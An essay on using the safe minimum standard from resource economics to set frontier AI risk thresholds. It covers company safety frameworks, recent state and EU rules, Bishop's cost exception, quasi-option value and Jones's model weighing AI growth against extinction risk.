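# The Safe Minimum Standard as a Rule for Setting Frontier AI Risk Thresholds

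## How AI risk thresholds work and the choice they leave open

The safe minimum standard is a rule from resource economics that people should avoid an irreversible loss, such as the loss of a species or a fishery, unless the cost of avoiding it is intolerable. A frontier AI risk threshold is a line that a developer or a government sets in advance for the most capable AI models. Once a model crosses it, the developer must add safeguards, hold back a release or stop work. The rule and the thresholds both deal with damage that may be irreversible and whose probability nobody can estimate well. Economists have argued about the safe minimum standard for decades, but AI thresholds date from 2023, and the people who write them have no agreed method for deciding where to set them.

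Most AI thresholds today are capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. An example would be the ability to guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, but they don't give values for X and Y. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on capabilities.

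Older industries state risk limits as probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear guidance treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In aviation the regulator sets the number, while AI developers mostly set their own thresholds and state no probability.

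An if-then commitment is a promise to apply specified safeguards or pause if a model reaches a given threshold of dangerous capability. A company can make this promise without settling whether any model will ever reach that threshold.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk that it should not exceed. It then chooses measurable signals of danger, such as performance on a test task, and measurable signals of protection, such as the success rate of a safeguard, with a threshold for each. Whenever a danger signal reaches its threshold, the matching protection signal must reach its own. Let R(k, m) be the risk from a model of capability k with mitigations of strength m, and let T be the tolerance, which the calculation takes as given. The developer needs the weakest m for which R(k, m) ≤ T. A lower T requires stronger safeguards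 at any dangerous level of capability, and if no available m satisfies the inequality, the developer has to delay the model.

### One commitment, from evaluation to response

OpenAI follows this sequence for biological and chemical weapons risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document written to meet Californian and European requirements, sorts models into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, measured against what the novice could do with the tools of 2021.

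Before a release, OpenAI's staff run evaluations that measure proxies for this ability, and the company decides beforehand which scores would suggest a new tier. Some of these tests can help rule the tier out, but none can establish on its own that the model has reached it. The company therefore also draws on red-teaming by human experts (deliberate attempts to bring out dangerous behaviour), outside consultation and more expensive third-party evaluations. It makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and has treated models as past a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

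OpenAI then adds safeguards suited to the model's abilities and how it plans to release the model, and assesses the residual risk that remains with them in place. If that risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company does not deploy the model unless further measures bring the risk down. If the risk is within those levels, with a safety margin, the company may release the model, and it records why it found the risk acceptable and what might overturn that finding. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework also has a "Critical" level for more dangerous abilities, which requires safeguards during development, whatever the release plans. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes the passage.

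The procedure is fairly detailed, except about what level of risk is acceptable. OpenAI counts any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as a severe harm, but it gives no figure for how probable such an incident may be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

### From company promises to law

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one that September under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed there to publish frameworks stating when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". In the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below the thresholds.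 Alongside the companies, 27 nations and the EU declared their intent to define such thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). The commitments are voluntary. Further organisations signed later, according to the page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and METR counts four of them.

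The policies the companies then wrote vary a good deal. When METR updated its survey on December 9, 2025, twelve developers had published policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Going by METR's lists, only six had all three elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. All twelve policies provided for their own revision. The count is already out of date for Anthropic, because it used version 2.2 of the company's policy and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1.

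Even companies with similar thresholds use them differently. Ziosi and colleagues describe Meta's thresholds as tripwires that lead to outcomes such as "do not release" or "stop development", with little detail on mitigation. Anthropic and OpenAI use theirs as ladders, where each higher threshold requires further safety and security measures.

Legislators have since made parts of this practice required by law. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). The act requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires the framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to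 identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer therefore chooses its own thresholds, and the state can hold it to them. The developer may also change a threshold if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its clause on thresholds, as published on the New York State Senate site, matches California's almost word for word but requires a description "in detail".

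American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) noted in October that Illinois had become the third state with such a law. Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices, a requirement no other American jurisdiction has, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company kept to its threshold, but would need a standard from elsewhere to judge whether the company put the threshold in the right place.

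The European Union asks developers for more explanation in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that they can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act as adopted gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. A signatory to the Code must set out and justify how it will determine whether a risk is acceptable, though the Code lets it choose the acceptable level. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, the signatory must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The Code also requires a safety margin, which Ziosi and colleagues say has to cover abilities that improve after the assessment, evaluations that fail to draw out everything a model can do, and safeguards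 that someone circumvents or switches off. They find that company policies often lack such margins.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Toward a Federal Framework* that a consensus is emerging on the duty to have and publish a safety framework, even though the US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### Choosing the trigger, and knowing when to depart from it

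None of these instruments contains a rule for choosing the threshold. In August 2025, Schuett, Choi and colleagues wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remained unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. Eight months later, Ziosi and colleagues still listed among the field's open problems how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms, and which decision-making approach can handle trade-offs when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to measure. More testing would reduce some of that uncertainty, but it would not settle which threshold to choose. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, on the OECD's AI policy site, participants in a discussion at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 acknowledged that setting a threshold means answering the question "how safe is safe enough?" and so involves value judgements, which a numerical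 probability can conceal.

The choice of baseline is one such implicit judgement. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, comparing the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. Other developers measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available systems already pose, using their own previous model or a competitor's as the baseline. When the baseline moves, each release can seem to add little risk while the total risk grows, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also find it unsettled whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

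It is no clearer when a company may depart from a threshold. Suppose a model crosses the threshold and the safeguards fall short, but withholding the model would be very costly. Koessler and colleagues list what someone would have to weigh (harms against benefits, the cost of mitigation, the treatment of uncertainty) and treat these considerations as unresolved. A company that can revise its own policy can always depart from a threshold by rewriting it, and the policy then gives no guidance on when that would be justified.

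Three rules could fill the gap:

- The expected-value rule is to choose the option with the best probability-weighted sum of benefits and harms.
- The precautionary rule is to restrict an activity that could cause grave harm before anyone has proven the harm, often by requiring its proponent to show that it is safe.
- The safe minimum standard is to avoid an irreversible loss unless the cost of avoiding it is intolerable.

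Some elements of expected-value reasoning already appear in company policies. Meta, for example, assesses benefits alongside risks, though Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. A web search found no one who has applied the safe minimum standard to AI thresholds by name. Writers on AI thresholds have looked to safety engineering instead. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, for example, Behrens and Özcan draw lessons from sectors such as nuclear energy and aviation.

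The test most similar to the standard's cost test comes from that tradition. British safety regulators require operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and an operator may stop only when the cost of reducing a risk further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the safety gained. Koessler and colleagues discuss this test as one way to bring cost into AI decisions. It compares the cost with the amount of risk removed, so someone has to estimate that amount. The safe minimum standard instead compares the cost with what a society can bear to give up, which the society may be able to judge even when no one can estimate the risk.

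In the Seoul commitments, and in the recommendations that Raman and colleagues built on them, "intolerable" describes a risk too high to accept. In the safe minimum standard, it describes a cost, the sacrifice so large that the duty to avoid the loss no longer applies. The two tests can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. If a model still carries a risk above its developer's threshold after every available safeguard, but forgoing it would mean a sacrifice that most people would find unbearable, the safe minimum standard would let the company proceed. The pledge that the UK government announced would require the company to hold the model back, because it has no exception for cost. If a model's remaining risk falls just below the threshold but still includes a real possibility of irreversible catastrophe, and a three-month delay would remove that possibility with little sacrifice,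 the safe minimum standard requires the delay even though the Seoul pledge permits the release.

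## The safe minimum standard and the case for it

Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, a resource economist at Berkeley, proposed the safe minimum standard in his 1952 book *Resource Conservation* and wrote that society should meet it "under all conditions". In 1978, Richard Bishop of the University of Wisconsin-Madison added the exception for intolerable costs, which separates the standard from the Seoul pledge. Most later economists have used his version. *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation* (Vaughn 1997) calls the standard perhaps Ciriacy-Wantrup's most enduring concept, though economists still disagree about what it requires.

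### The rule of 1952

Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote the rule for renewable resources that can fall too low to recover, such as a species, farmland or a groundwater basin. The rule is to keep the resource out of what he called the critical zone. This is the range of conditions just above the point of no return, where further decline could become impossible or uneconomic to reverse. A species enters it when so few animals or so little habitat remain that its survival is in doubt.

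*Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard* (Seidl and Tisdell, 2000) shows this in a diagram. Let S be the stock of the resource, T the threshold below which restoring it would cost more than it is worth, and V the upper edge of the critical zone, with V greater than T. The standard requires S ≥ V, and the distance from T to V is a safety margin. Nobody knows T exactly, and therefore V, so a cautious manager would keep the stock higher still. Several later economists assumed that someone could calculate the threshold and let the stock fall almost to it, which Seidl and Tisdell consider a violation of the rule's basic assumptions. Charles Perrings and David Pearce showed in 1994 that ordinary optimisation has a similar result. Where damage jumps suddenly at a threshold, a planner who maximises net benefits will allow activity to come very close to it.

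The threshold T is economic. A loss is biologically irreversible when no amount of money could restore the resource. It is economically irreversible when restoration is possible but would cost more than society thinks it is worth. A declining stock can reach the point of economic irreversibility first. For example, an overfished stock might recover if boats stayed in harbour for thirty years, but a region that lives by fishing might never accept the closure. Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote that economic irreversibility depends on "technology, wants, and social institutions". The threshold therefore moves when any of these changes, and biologists alone cannot locate it. According to Seidl and Tisdell, deciding that a loss is economically irreversible is partly a value judgement.

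Because thresholds are hard to find, Ciriacy-Wantrup advised against stating the standard as a single quantity. To set a minimum population for a species, biologists would need to study each population separately, and in most cases they still could not determine the number. He thought it more practical to specify conservation practices that keep the resource out of the critical zone, or conditions that people must maintain. In 1961 he suggested such a condition for rivers, which was to keep enough dissolved oxygen in the water for fish to stay healthy. Officials can measure the oxygen without counting the fish or putting a price on them. Communities that share a fishery or a forest often do something similar, limiting how, when and where members may use it without capping the total catch or harvest.

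Such practices can make the standard look like a regulation that prescribes particular methods. Economists tend to dislike such regulations because they discourage cheaper methods. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, reply that the standard is the goal of keeping enough animals and habitat to make extinction very unlikely. They suggest that "safe minimum state of conservation" would have been a better name. The two accounts are compatible if the practices serve as a working definition of the goal. Someone then has to keep checking that the practices work, because the resource could decline even if everyone followed them.

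Ciriacy-Wantrup also required anyone proposing a conservation practice to show that it avoids the critical zone and that no other practice would do so more cheaply. The economist's task is therefore to compare the costs of different ways to meet the standard, not to weigh those costs against the benefits of conservation to decide whether to meet it.

He needed no exception because he expected the costs to be small. Bishop (1972), in *Conceptual Economic Issues in Conserving the California Condor*, explains that if society acts early and chooses its tools well, the cost is small in absolute terms and relative to both the losses it may prevent and spending on national defence and public health. Bishop compares it to an insurance premium, a modest, certain payment that avoids a much larger possible loss. He limits the claim to threats that people cause, since protecting a resource against natural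 decline could be cheap or very expensive. Seidl and Tisdell doubt that the assumption of small costs still holds, because conservation problems were mostly local in the 1950s and many are now global.

### The exception for unacceptable costs

Bishop's 1978 version is to adopt the standard unless the social costs of doing so are "unacceptably large". *The Economics of Endangered Species* (Bishop 1977), a staff paper, gives the reasons for this exception. Ciriacy-Wantrup had likened the standard to a strategy from game theory that minimises the largest possible loss. Taken literally, that strategy would require society to accept almost any cost smaller than the worst loss it could imagine. Bishop observed that people do not live like that. They drive cars and start businesses, and they accept some chance of disaster when safety becomes too expensive. A homeowner buys fire insurance at a reasonable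 premium but may go without it at an exorbitant one. Bishop added that nobody can foresee all the possible losses from an extinction, so if protection is very expensive, nobody can be sure that protecting the species minimises the largest possible loss.

Bishop measured the cost of meeting the standard as B<sub>d</sub> − B<sub>p</sub>′, where B<sub>d</sub> is the net benefit of developing the resource and B<sub>p</sub>′ is the part of conservation's net benefit that economists can measure. His example was the California condor, a vulture of which about 50 were left, and whose main nesting area looked promising for oil. He put B<sub>d</sub> at about $3 million a year, which he considered a small sacrifice for American society. Since the measurable benefits of conservation could only reduce that figure, he saw no need to estimate them.

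John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher, who worked within cost-benefit analysis, had arrived at nearly the same formula. As Bishop reads them, they too would choose preservation unless B<sub>d</sub> − B<sub>p</sub>′ was unacceptably large. The two approaches could lead to the same decision about the condor from the same numbers, but they differ on what "unacceptably large" means. For Krutilla and Fisher, it depends on whether unmeasured benefits, such as the value of keeping options open, would probably close the gap. For Bishop, it depends on how much the present generation is willing to give up for later ones, a decision he held that economists can inform but not make.

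According to Seidl and Tisdell, Bishop's wording led later economists to turn the rule into an aid to cost-benefit analysis. Because a large enough cost could now override the standard, several of them used cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a cost was large enough, even though Bishop had said that this question went beyond economics. Crowards (1998), in *Safe Minimum Standards*, describes the standard as a supplement to cost-benefit analysis and would subtract the expected benefits of preservation from those of development before asking whether the cost is acceptable. The subtraction makes sense because, if the whole benefit of a development counted as the cost of stopping it, the largest and possibly most destructive projects would qualify for the exception most easily. But it requires someone to estimate the expected benefits of preservation, and Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the standard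 because he thought nobody could do this reliably.

His writings support Seidl and Tisdell on method. He denied that planners could handle uncertainty by taking the most probable net revenue and discounting it, and he liked the oxygen standard partly because it avoided putting a money value on clean water. But his aim was closer to that of other economists. Bishop and Scott point out that he treated the greatest net benefit to society as the theoretical ideal, and thought the standard was often "the most practical approximation of the social optimum". He wanted the results that cost-benefit analysis is meant to produce, but doubted that anyone could reach them by calculation when a loss was uncertain and irreversible.

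### Large losses, unknown odds and later generations

Bishop and Scott find that the case for the standard rests on three premises: irreversible environmental harm may cause very large long-run losses, nobody knows whether it will, and society wants to treat later generations fairly. Advocates conclude that avoiding such harm should have a high priority, even when the measured benefits are less than the costs.

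The argument that extinctions could cause large losses begins with people's dependence on other species, which they often don't notice. Crops need many soil organisms that recycle waste and hold moisture, and plant breeders have found valuable genes in wild relatives of potatoes, wheat and barley. People often discover a species' usefulness late. Bishop notes that some American states paid bounties for horseshoe crabs, yet medical researchers came to use the animals to detect bacterial toxins. When he wrote in 1977, scientists had screened only about 2 percent of the world's 200,000 flowering plant species for alkaloids, the compounds that include morphine and quinine.

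Social change can alter a resource's value just as much. The American bison once supported the whole economy of the Plains Indians, and little more than a century later people valued it as something to see and as a source of genes for cattle breeding. Bishop's examples are convincing evidence that today's prices are a poor guide to what a species may be worth in a hundred years. They are weaker evidence of how often a neglected species becomes valuable, because he chose cases in which one did.

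Bishop and Scott's most original argument is that people know even less about extinction than the economists' term "pure uncertainty" implies. Under pure uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Under what Bishop and Scott call "nescience", decision-makers know that they cannot list all the possible outcomes. They also do not know the probabilities, and often cannot say how large the gains and losses would be. Before researchers discovered the drug taxol in the Pacific yew, nobody could have counted it as a reason to keep the tree. Even an outcome that people can imagine, such as finding a cure for some form of cancer in a species, is hard to value. Its worth depends on when someone develops the cure, how common the cancer is by then, what other treatments exist and how rich people have become.

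This creates a problem for the expected-value rule, whose sum Σ p<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> needs a probability p<sub>i</sub> and a value x<sub>i</sub> for every possible outcome. If some outcomes are missing from the list, the probabilities of the rest add up to 1 − q rather than 1, where q is the probability of a surprise, meaning an outcome that nobody has described. To complete the calculation, an analyst has to guess both q and the average value of a surprise. If a surprise could be very harmful, these guesses may largely determine the answer.

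Development can also bring benefits that nobody foresaw, so nescience alone does not favour caution. The case for waiting depends on an asymmetry that Bishop mentions in a footnote to the condor example. Oil left in the ground can still be extracted later, so protecting the condor only postpones the benefit of the oil, while extinction would permanently end the benefit of the condor. A society that expects surprises has reason to wait if waiting keeps both options open, but less reason if waiting also loses something permanently. Bishop and Scott admit that they have done little more than describe the problem of deciding under nescience, and that their step from nescience to caution rests on intuition. They offer the standard as a rule of thumb for people with limited knowledge and time.

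Their argument about fairness starts from the common view that the living hold the earth's resources in trust for later generations. American trust law has developed over more than a century, and courts expect trustees to be more careful than people who manage their own money. The prudence of a businessman in trade or speculation is not enough. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 1950 that a trustee's primary duty is to preserve the trust's assets and keep the principal safe. By analogy, the present generation should put conserving resources ahead of maximising growth.

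The comparison with trustees justifies more caution than the comparison with insurance, because a trustee risks other people's property, while an uninsured homeowner mostly risks his own. But a trustee may sell one asset and buy another, so the duty to preserve the principal protects a particular species only if nothing else could replace it. Economists and ecologists disagree about how far other forms of wealth can replace nature. The present generation is also a beneficiary, so a fair trustee could not ask it for unlimited sacrifice. Bishop's exception for unacceptable costs allows for this.

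One objection is that later generations will probably be richer and better able to look after themselves. Bishop and Scott answer that gross domestic product overstates past progress because it leaves out environmental damage, and that nobody knows how long growth will last.

### Four ways to read the rule

Suppose a dam would wipe out the only population of a certain fish, and the dam's measured benefits exceed those of keeping the fish by $10 million a year. Economists who all claim to follow the safe minimum standard could give different advice on whether to build it.

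Some would treat the standard as a binding limit and reject the dam whatever it was worth. Ciriacy-Wantrup's words "under all conditions" support this view, as do economists who want society to set fixed limits on the use of nature and let markets operate within them. But Bishop and Scott suspect that most advocates could imagine circumstances in which society ought to choose to let a species go extinct. They note that Ciriacy-Wantrup also called the standard "an objective of conservation policy", which suggests that other objectives could take precedence.

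Bishop and Scott describe a milder use of the standard, as a soft constraint. For the study, analysts assume that the fish must survive, then find the cheapest way to ensure this and report its cost. Giving up the dam costs $10 million a year, but a smaller dam or a different site might save the fish for less. Officials then decide whether to pay the "price tag". An economist who believes in expected values could accept this exercise, because it estimates a cost and leaves the decision open.

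The economist J. C. Rolfe argued in 1995 that the standard might serve best as a flag for closer study. The threat to the fish would prompt a more thorough analysis of costs and benefits, and the builders could proceed if the dam's benefits still exceeded its costs. Used this way, the standard may improve the estimates that go into the expected-value rule, but it is not an alternative to that rule.

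*Sustainability* (Norton and Toman, 1997) suggests a "two-tiered" system, which *Sustainable Decisionmaking* (Toman, 1998) explains in more detail. Society first decides which criteria a case calls for, then evaluates the case by those criteria. Conventional cost-benefit analysis is usually adequate for small and short-lived damage. When damage may be large and lasting, decision-makers also need evidence about the limits of ecosystems and about social norms, such as fairness to later generations. For the dam, officials would first ask whether the extinction is serious enough to remove from ordinary trade-offs. If they decided it was, a surplus of $10 million a year would not by itself justify building it.

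Toman had drawn the boundary between the two kinds of case in a 1994 article, included in EPA's 1995 volume of workshop papers, *Integrating the Environment and the Economy*. His chart is a square with the cost of an environmental impact on the vertical axis and its reversibility on the horizontal one. Cost-benefit analysis governs low-cost, reversible impacts in the lower right corner, and the safe minimum standard governs high-cost, irreversible ones in the upper left. The line between them is deliberately fuzzy. Toman expected that ecologists would tend to draw it more vertically, to limit irreversible damage even when the cost was fairly low, while economists who trust in substitutes would draw it more horizontally. In the upper left corner, anyone who wants to accept the damage faces a higher burden of proof, though society may still accept it if the cost of preservation would be "intolerable".

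Accounts of the scheme number the tiers differently. Seidl and Tisdell put the standard on the first tier, as a framework for everyday decisions, while Bishop and Scott put routine choices on the first tier and the standard on the second. The order matters less than having a separate step to decide what kind of case it is before anyone weighs the costs.

Bishop's rule, with its exception, fits this last reading best. An intolerable cost can override it, so it is weaker than a binding limit, but it is stronger than a flag because a modest surplus of benefits is not enough to override it. Alan Randall and Michael Farmer, whom Bishop and Scott quote, wanted a rule of the same strength. It would exclude biodiversity from routine trade-offs, in which giving up 90 cents' worth of it for a dollar's worth of ground beef counts as a gain. Relaxing the standard would require "a serious and searching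 decision process".

### Whether the losses would be large

Critics can reject the argument's first premise by denying that extinctions would cause large losses. Bishop and Scott consider Simpson and Craft's (1996) *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research* the most rigorous attempt to estimate the loss. It examines one commonly cited benefit of wild species, that some may yield new drugs.

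Their model places patients around a circle according to the drug that would suit each one best. Each of 10 million species has the same small chance of providing a drug, which lands at a random point on the circle, and a patient benefits less from a drug the further away it lies. With so many species, a drug that the world misses through an extinction would probably have had a close substitute. The value of one species in the model is approximately

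v = (5/12 − τ) × π / n

where n is the number of species, π is the drug industry's expected profit before research costs, and τ is the share of that profit that goes to research. Simpson and Craft put the present value of all future profits at about $4 trillion and the research share at about one third, which makes a single species worth about $33,000.

To value a catastrophe, they added up the losses as the number of species falls from 10 million to 7.5 million. Losing this 25 percent of species would cost about $111 billion. That was about 0.4 percent of one year's world product at the time, or about 0.01 percent a year when spread over time at a 3 percent discount rate. They took the cost of stabilising greenhouse gas emissions to be between 0.8 and 2.2 percent of world product, roughly a hundred times the benefit to drug research.

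The figure depends heavily on research costs. Simpson and Craft's own estimate of research spending, $1.5 trillion, would make τ equal to 0.375 instead of one third, which would halve the result. Leaving out research costs would raise the original figure fivefold, to about $560 billion. Even that is only a little over 2 percent of one year's world product, so the losses stay modest within the model.

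Bishop and Scott therefore question the model's scope and assumptions. It covers only drugs, as Simpson and Craft themselves stress, and leaves out agriculture, energy and the support that ecosystems give to human life. It also assumes that drugs substitute for one another quite easily. Simpson and Craft had remarked that aspirin helps with some symptoms of AIDS but does not cure it, and Bishop and Scott objected that this would be little comfort to a patient. When Craft and Simpson later tried a second model without this assumption, they concluded that the value of a species depended on the choice of model and parameters.

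Bishop and Scott also object to judging a loss by its share of world product. AIDS had little effect on national income in rich countries, yet they treated it as a serious problem and spent heavily on it. Discounting also raises a problem of fairness, since at 3 percent a loss of one dollar a century from now counts as only five cents today.

Simpson and Craft give good reason to think that the hope of new drugs cannot justify very large sacrifices, but their estimate does not cover most other possible losses. Bishop and Scott cannot show that those losses would be large. They accept that later generations may find that extinctions made little difference, and base their case on the possibility that the difference will be large. A bare possibility is too weak a test, because almost any activity could conceivably end in disaster, and Bishop and Scott themselves doubt that the worst conceivable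 consequence should govern a decision. Advocates of the standard need to describe how a large loss could happen and give some reason to take it seriously, even if they cannot attach a probability to it.

### What an AI version would have to reproduce

The standard suits species unusually well, as Bishop and Scott acknowledge, because for practical purposes a species is either extinct or not. They wrote that nobody had worked out how to define the standard for ecosystems or for genetic diversity within a species, and that defining it for global warming would be harder still.

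Bishop reports that the economist Allen Kneese extended the same principles to a technology, nuclear power, in 1973. Kneese argued that the extra cost of generating electricity from coal was too small to justify the risks of spreading dangerous, long-lived radioactive materials. But coal also has lasting effects, including its contribution to climate change, so choosing it would not avoid all irreversible harm.

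To apply the standard to AI thresholds, people would need to find counterparts for these features of the original setting:

- a loss that would be impossible or uneconomic to reverse, and a plausible account of how AI could cause it
- a critical zone that people can recognise while they can still turn back, even if they cannot locate the threshold itself
- practices or conditions that keep developers out of that zone, and some way to check that they work
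- several ways to meet the standard, so that society can choose the cheapest
- a cost of caution that is small if action comes early, and that people can estimate more reliably than the loss
- benefits that society can still obtain later if it waits, like the oil under the condor's nesting area
- a cautious option that does not create a comparable risk of irreversible loss
- people who would bear the loss but have no say in the decision, as later generations do in the case of extinction
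- an authority that can enforce the standard, and a public process for deciding when its cost has become unacceptable.

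## The expected-value case for weighing risks against benefits

Economists who prefer the expected-value rule object that the safe minimum standard makes little use of probabilities, even reliable ones. Suppose two AI models have crossed the same capability threshold, and delaying either would cost $1 billion, a tolerable sum for a rich country. Experts put the chance of an irreversible catastrophe at one in 50 for the first model and one in five million for the second. If both dangers are plausible enough for the standard to apply, it requires delaying both models, whereas a planner using the expected-value rule could delay the first and release the second.

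In 2024, Koessler and colleagues saw a similar problem in company policies. Companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. This can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may never get access to the model, or society may strengthen its defences in time.

Calculation also helps people treat different risks consistently. Suppose a company's safeguards against cyberattacks cost $2 million for each death they prevent on average, while its safeguards against chemical weapons cost $200 million. Moving some money from chemical to cyber safeguards would save more lives at no extra cost. Nobody would notice the imbalance by comparing two capability thresholds, since one describes hacking skills and the other chemistry. Koessler and colleagues point out that estimating both risks in the same units would reveal it,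 even if the company set no formal risk thresholds.

An expected-value calculation also includes what people lose while they wait. The oil under the condor's nesting area will still be there in ten years, but a patient who dies before an AI system helps to find a treatment cannot benefit from it later. The expected-value rule counts such losses from the start, whereas the safe minimum standard lets them change the decision only once they become intolerable. Under the expected-value rule, a delay therefore has to reduce the risk by enough to justify these losses.

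### The value of waiting to learn

A planner who weighs risks against benefits may still decide to wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that taking an irreversible step means giving up the chance to decide later with better information, a loss that a simple comparison of benefits and harms leaves out. The value of that chance is called quasi-option value, and it exists even for a planner who is not averse to risk.

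Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone could then copy and keep. While public, the model would bring benefits of $10 billion in each of two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it will cause $150 billion of damage in the second period if it is public by then. Researchers will find out whether it is dangerous before the second period begins. The developer has three options:

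- Publishing now is worth 10 + 10 − (0.1 × 150) = $5 billion.
- Never publishing is worth nothing.
- Waiting, then publishing only if the model is safe, is worth 0.9 × 10 = $9 billion.

A planner who compared only "now" with "never" would publish now, but waiting is worth $4 billion more. This advantage comes entirely from learning. If the researchers discovered nothing, publishing in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −$5 billion, so a planner who had waited would never publish and would gain nothing. The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with the research minus the value of waiting without it, here $9 billion.

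If the research were less reliable, with only a 50 percent chance of exposing a dangerous model, waiting would be worth $2 billion and the developer should publish now. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice only if the research would expose a dangerous model more than 71 percent of the time. A first-period benefit above $14 billion would also make publishing the better choice. If people can learn about a danger only by using the model, a limited release that the developer can reverse may be worth more than waiting.

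A critic can argue that quasi-option value makes the safe minimum standard unnecessary. The standard protects species whose value people may discover later, but a proper calculation already counts that possible discovery as a benefit of preservation. The standard would therefore change the decision only when this benefit is too small to justify preserving the species, and the critic sees no reason to make an exception in those cases.

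Advocates can reply that this calculation also fails under nescience, because nobody can list everything that people might learn about a wild species. The quasi-option value also disappears when nobody expects to learn anything, however large the possible loss. Suppose the research would reveal nothing and the benefits were $20 billion in each period. Publishing now would be worth 20 + 20 − 15 = $25 billion, so the planner would publish and accept a 10 percent chance of the damage. If the damage were irreversible, the safe minimum standard would instead require the planner to keep the weights private, as long as society could bear to give up the $40 billion.

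The critic is right about dangers that good tests could reveal fairly soon. Both rules may lead to waiting in these cases, and the expected-value calculation also shows how much delay is worth accepting. The advocates have the better argument about dangers that depend on questions testing may never settle, such as how a system would behave once nobody could switch it off.

### Growth against extinction

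The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied the expected-value rule to the largest possible loss. In his first model, society chooses T, the number of years for which it runs advanced AI. Consumption per person grows at rate g during those years, and each year carries a risk δ of human extinction, so humanity survives with probability e<sup>−δT</sup>. Running AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

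δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for a person whose consumption is c. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the extra growth. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000 a person.

In Jones's illustration, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and the extinction risk is 1 percent a year. Society should then run AI until v reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

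With γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of life then rises slowly, and v reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that period is about one in three.

With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, well-being is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 now and can never exceed 7, however rich people become, so they have much to lose and little to gain. Here v reaches 10 after only 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is about 4 percent. Many economists consider γ above 1 more realistic than log utility, where γ = 1.

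The extinction risk matters just as much. At 2 percent a year, the expected loss is 2% × 6 = 12 percent of a year's consumption, which exceeds the 10 percent growth. Society should then not run advanced AI at all, even with log utility. People may also disagree because their incomes differ. Extra consumption is worth more to the poor, so Jones expects them to accept more risk than the rich.

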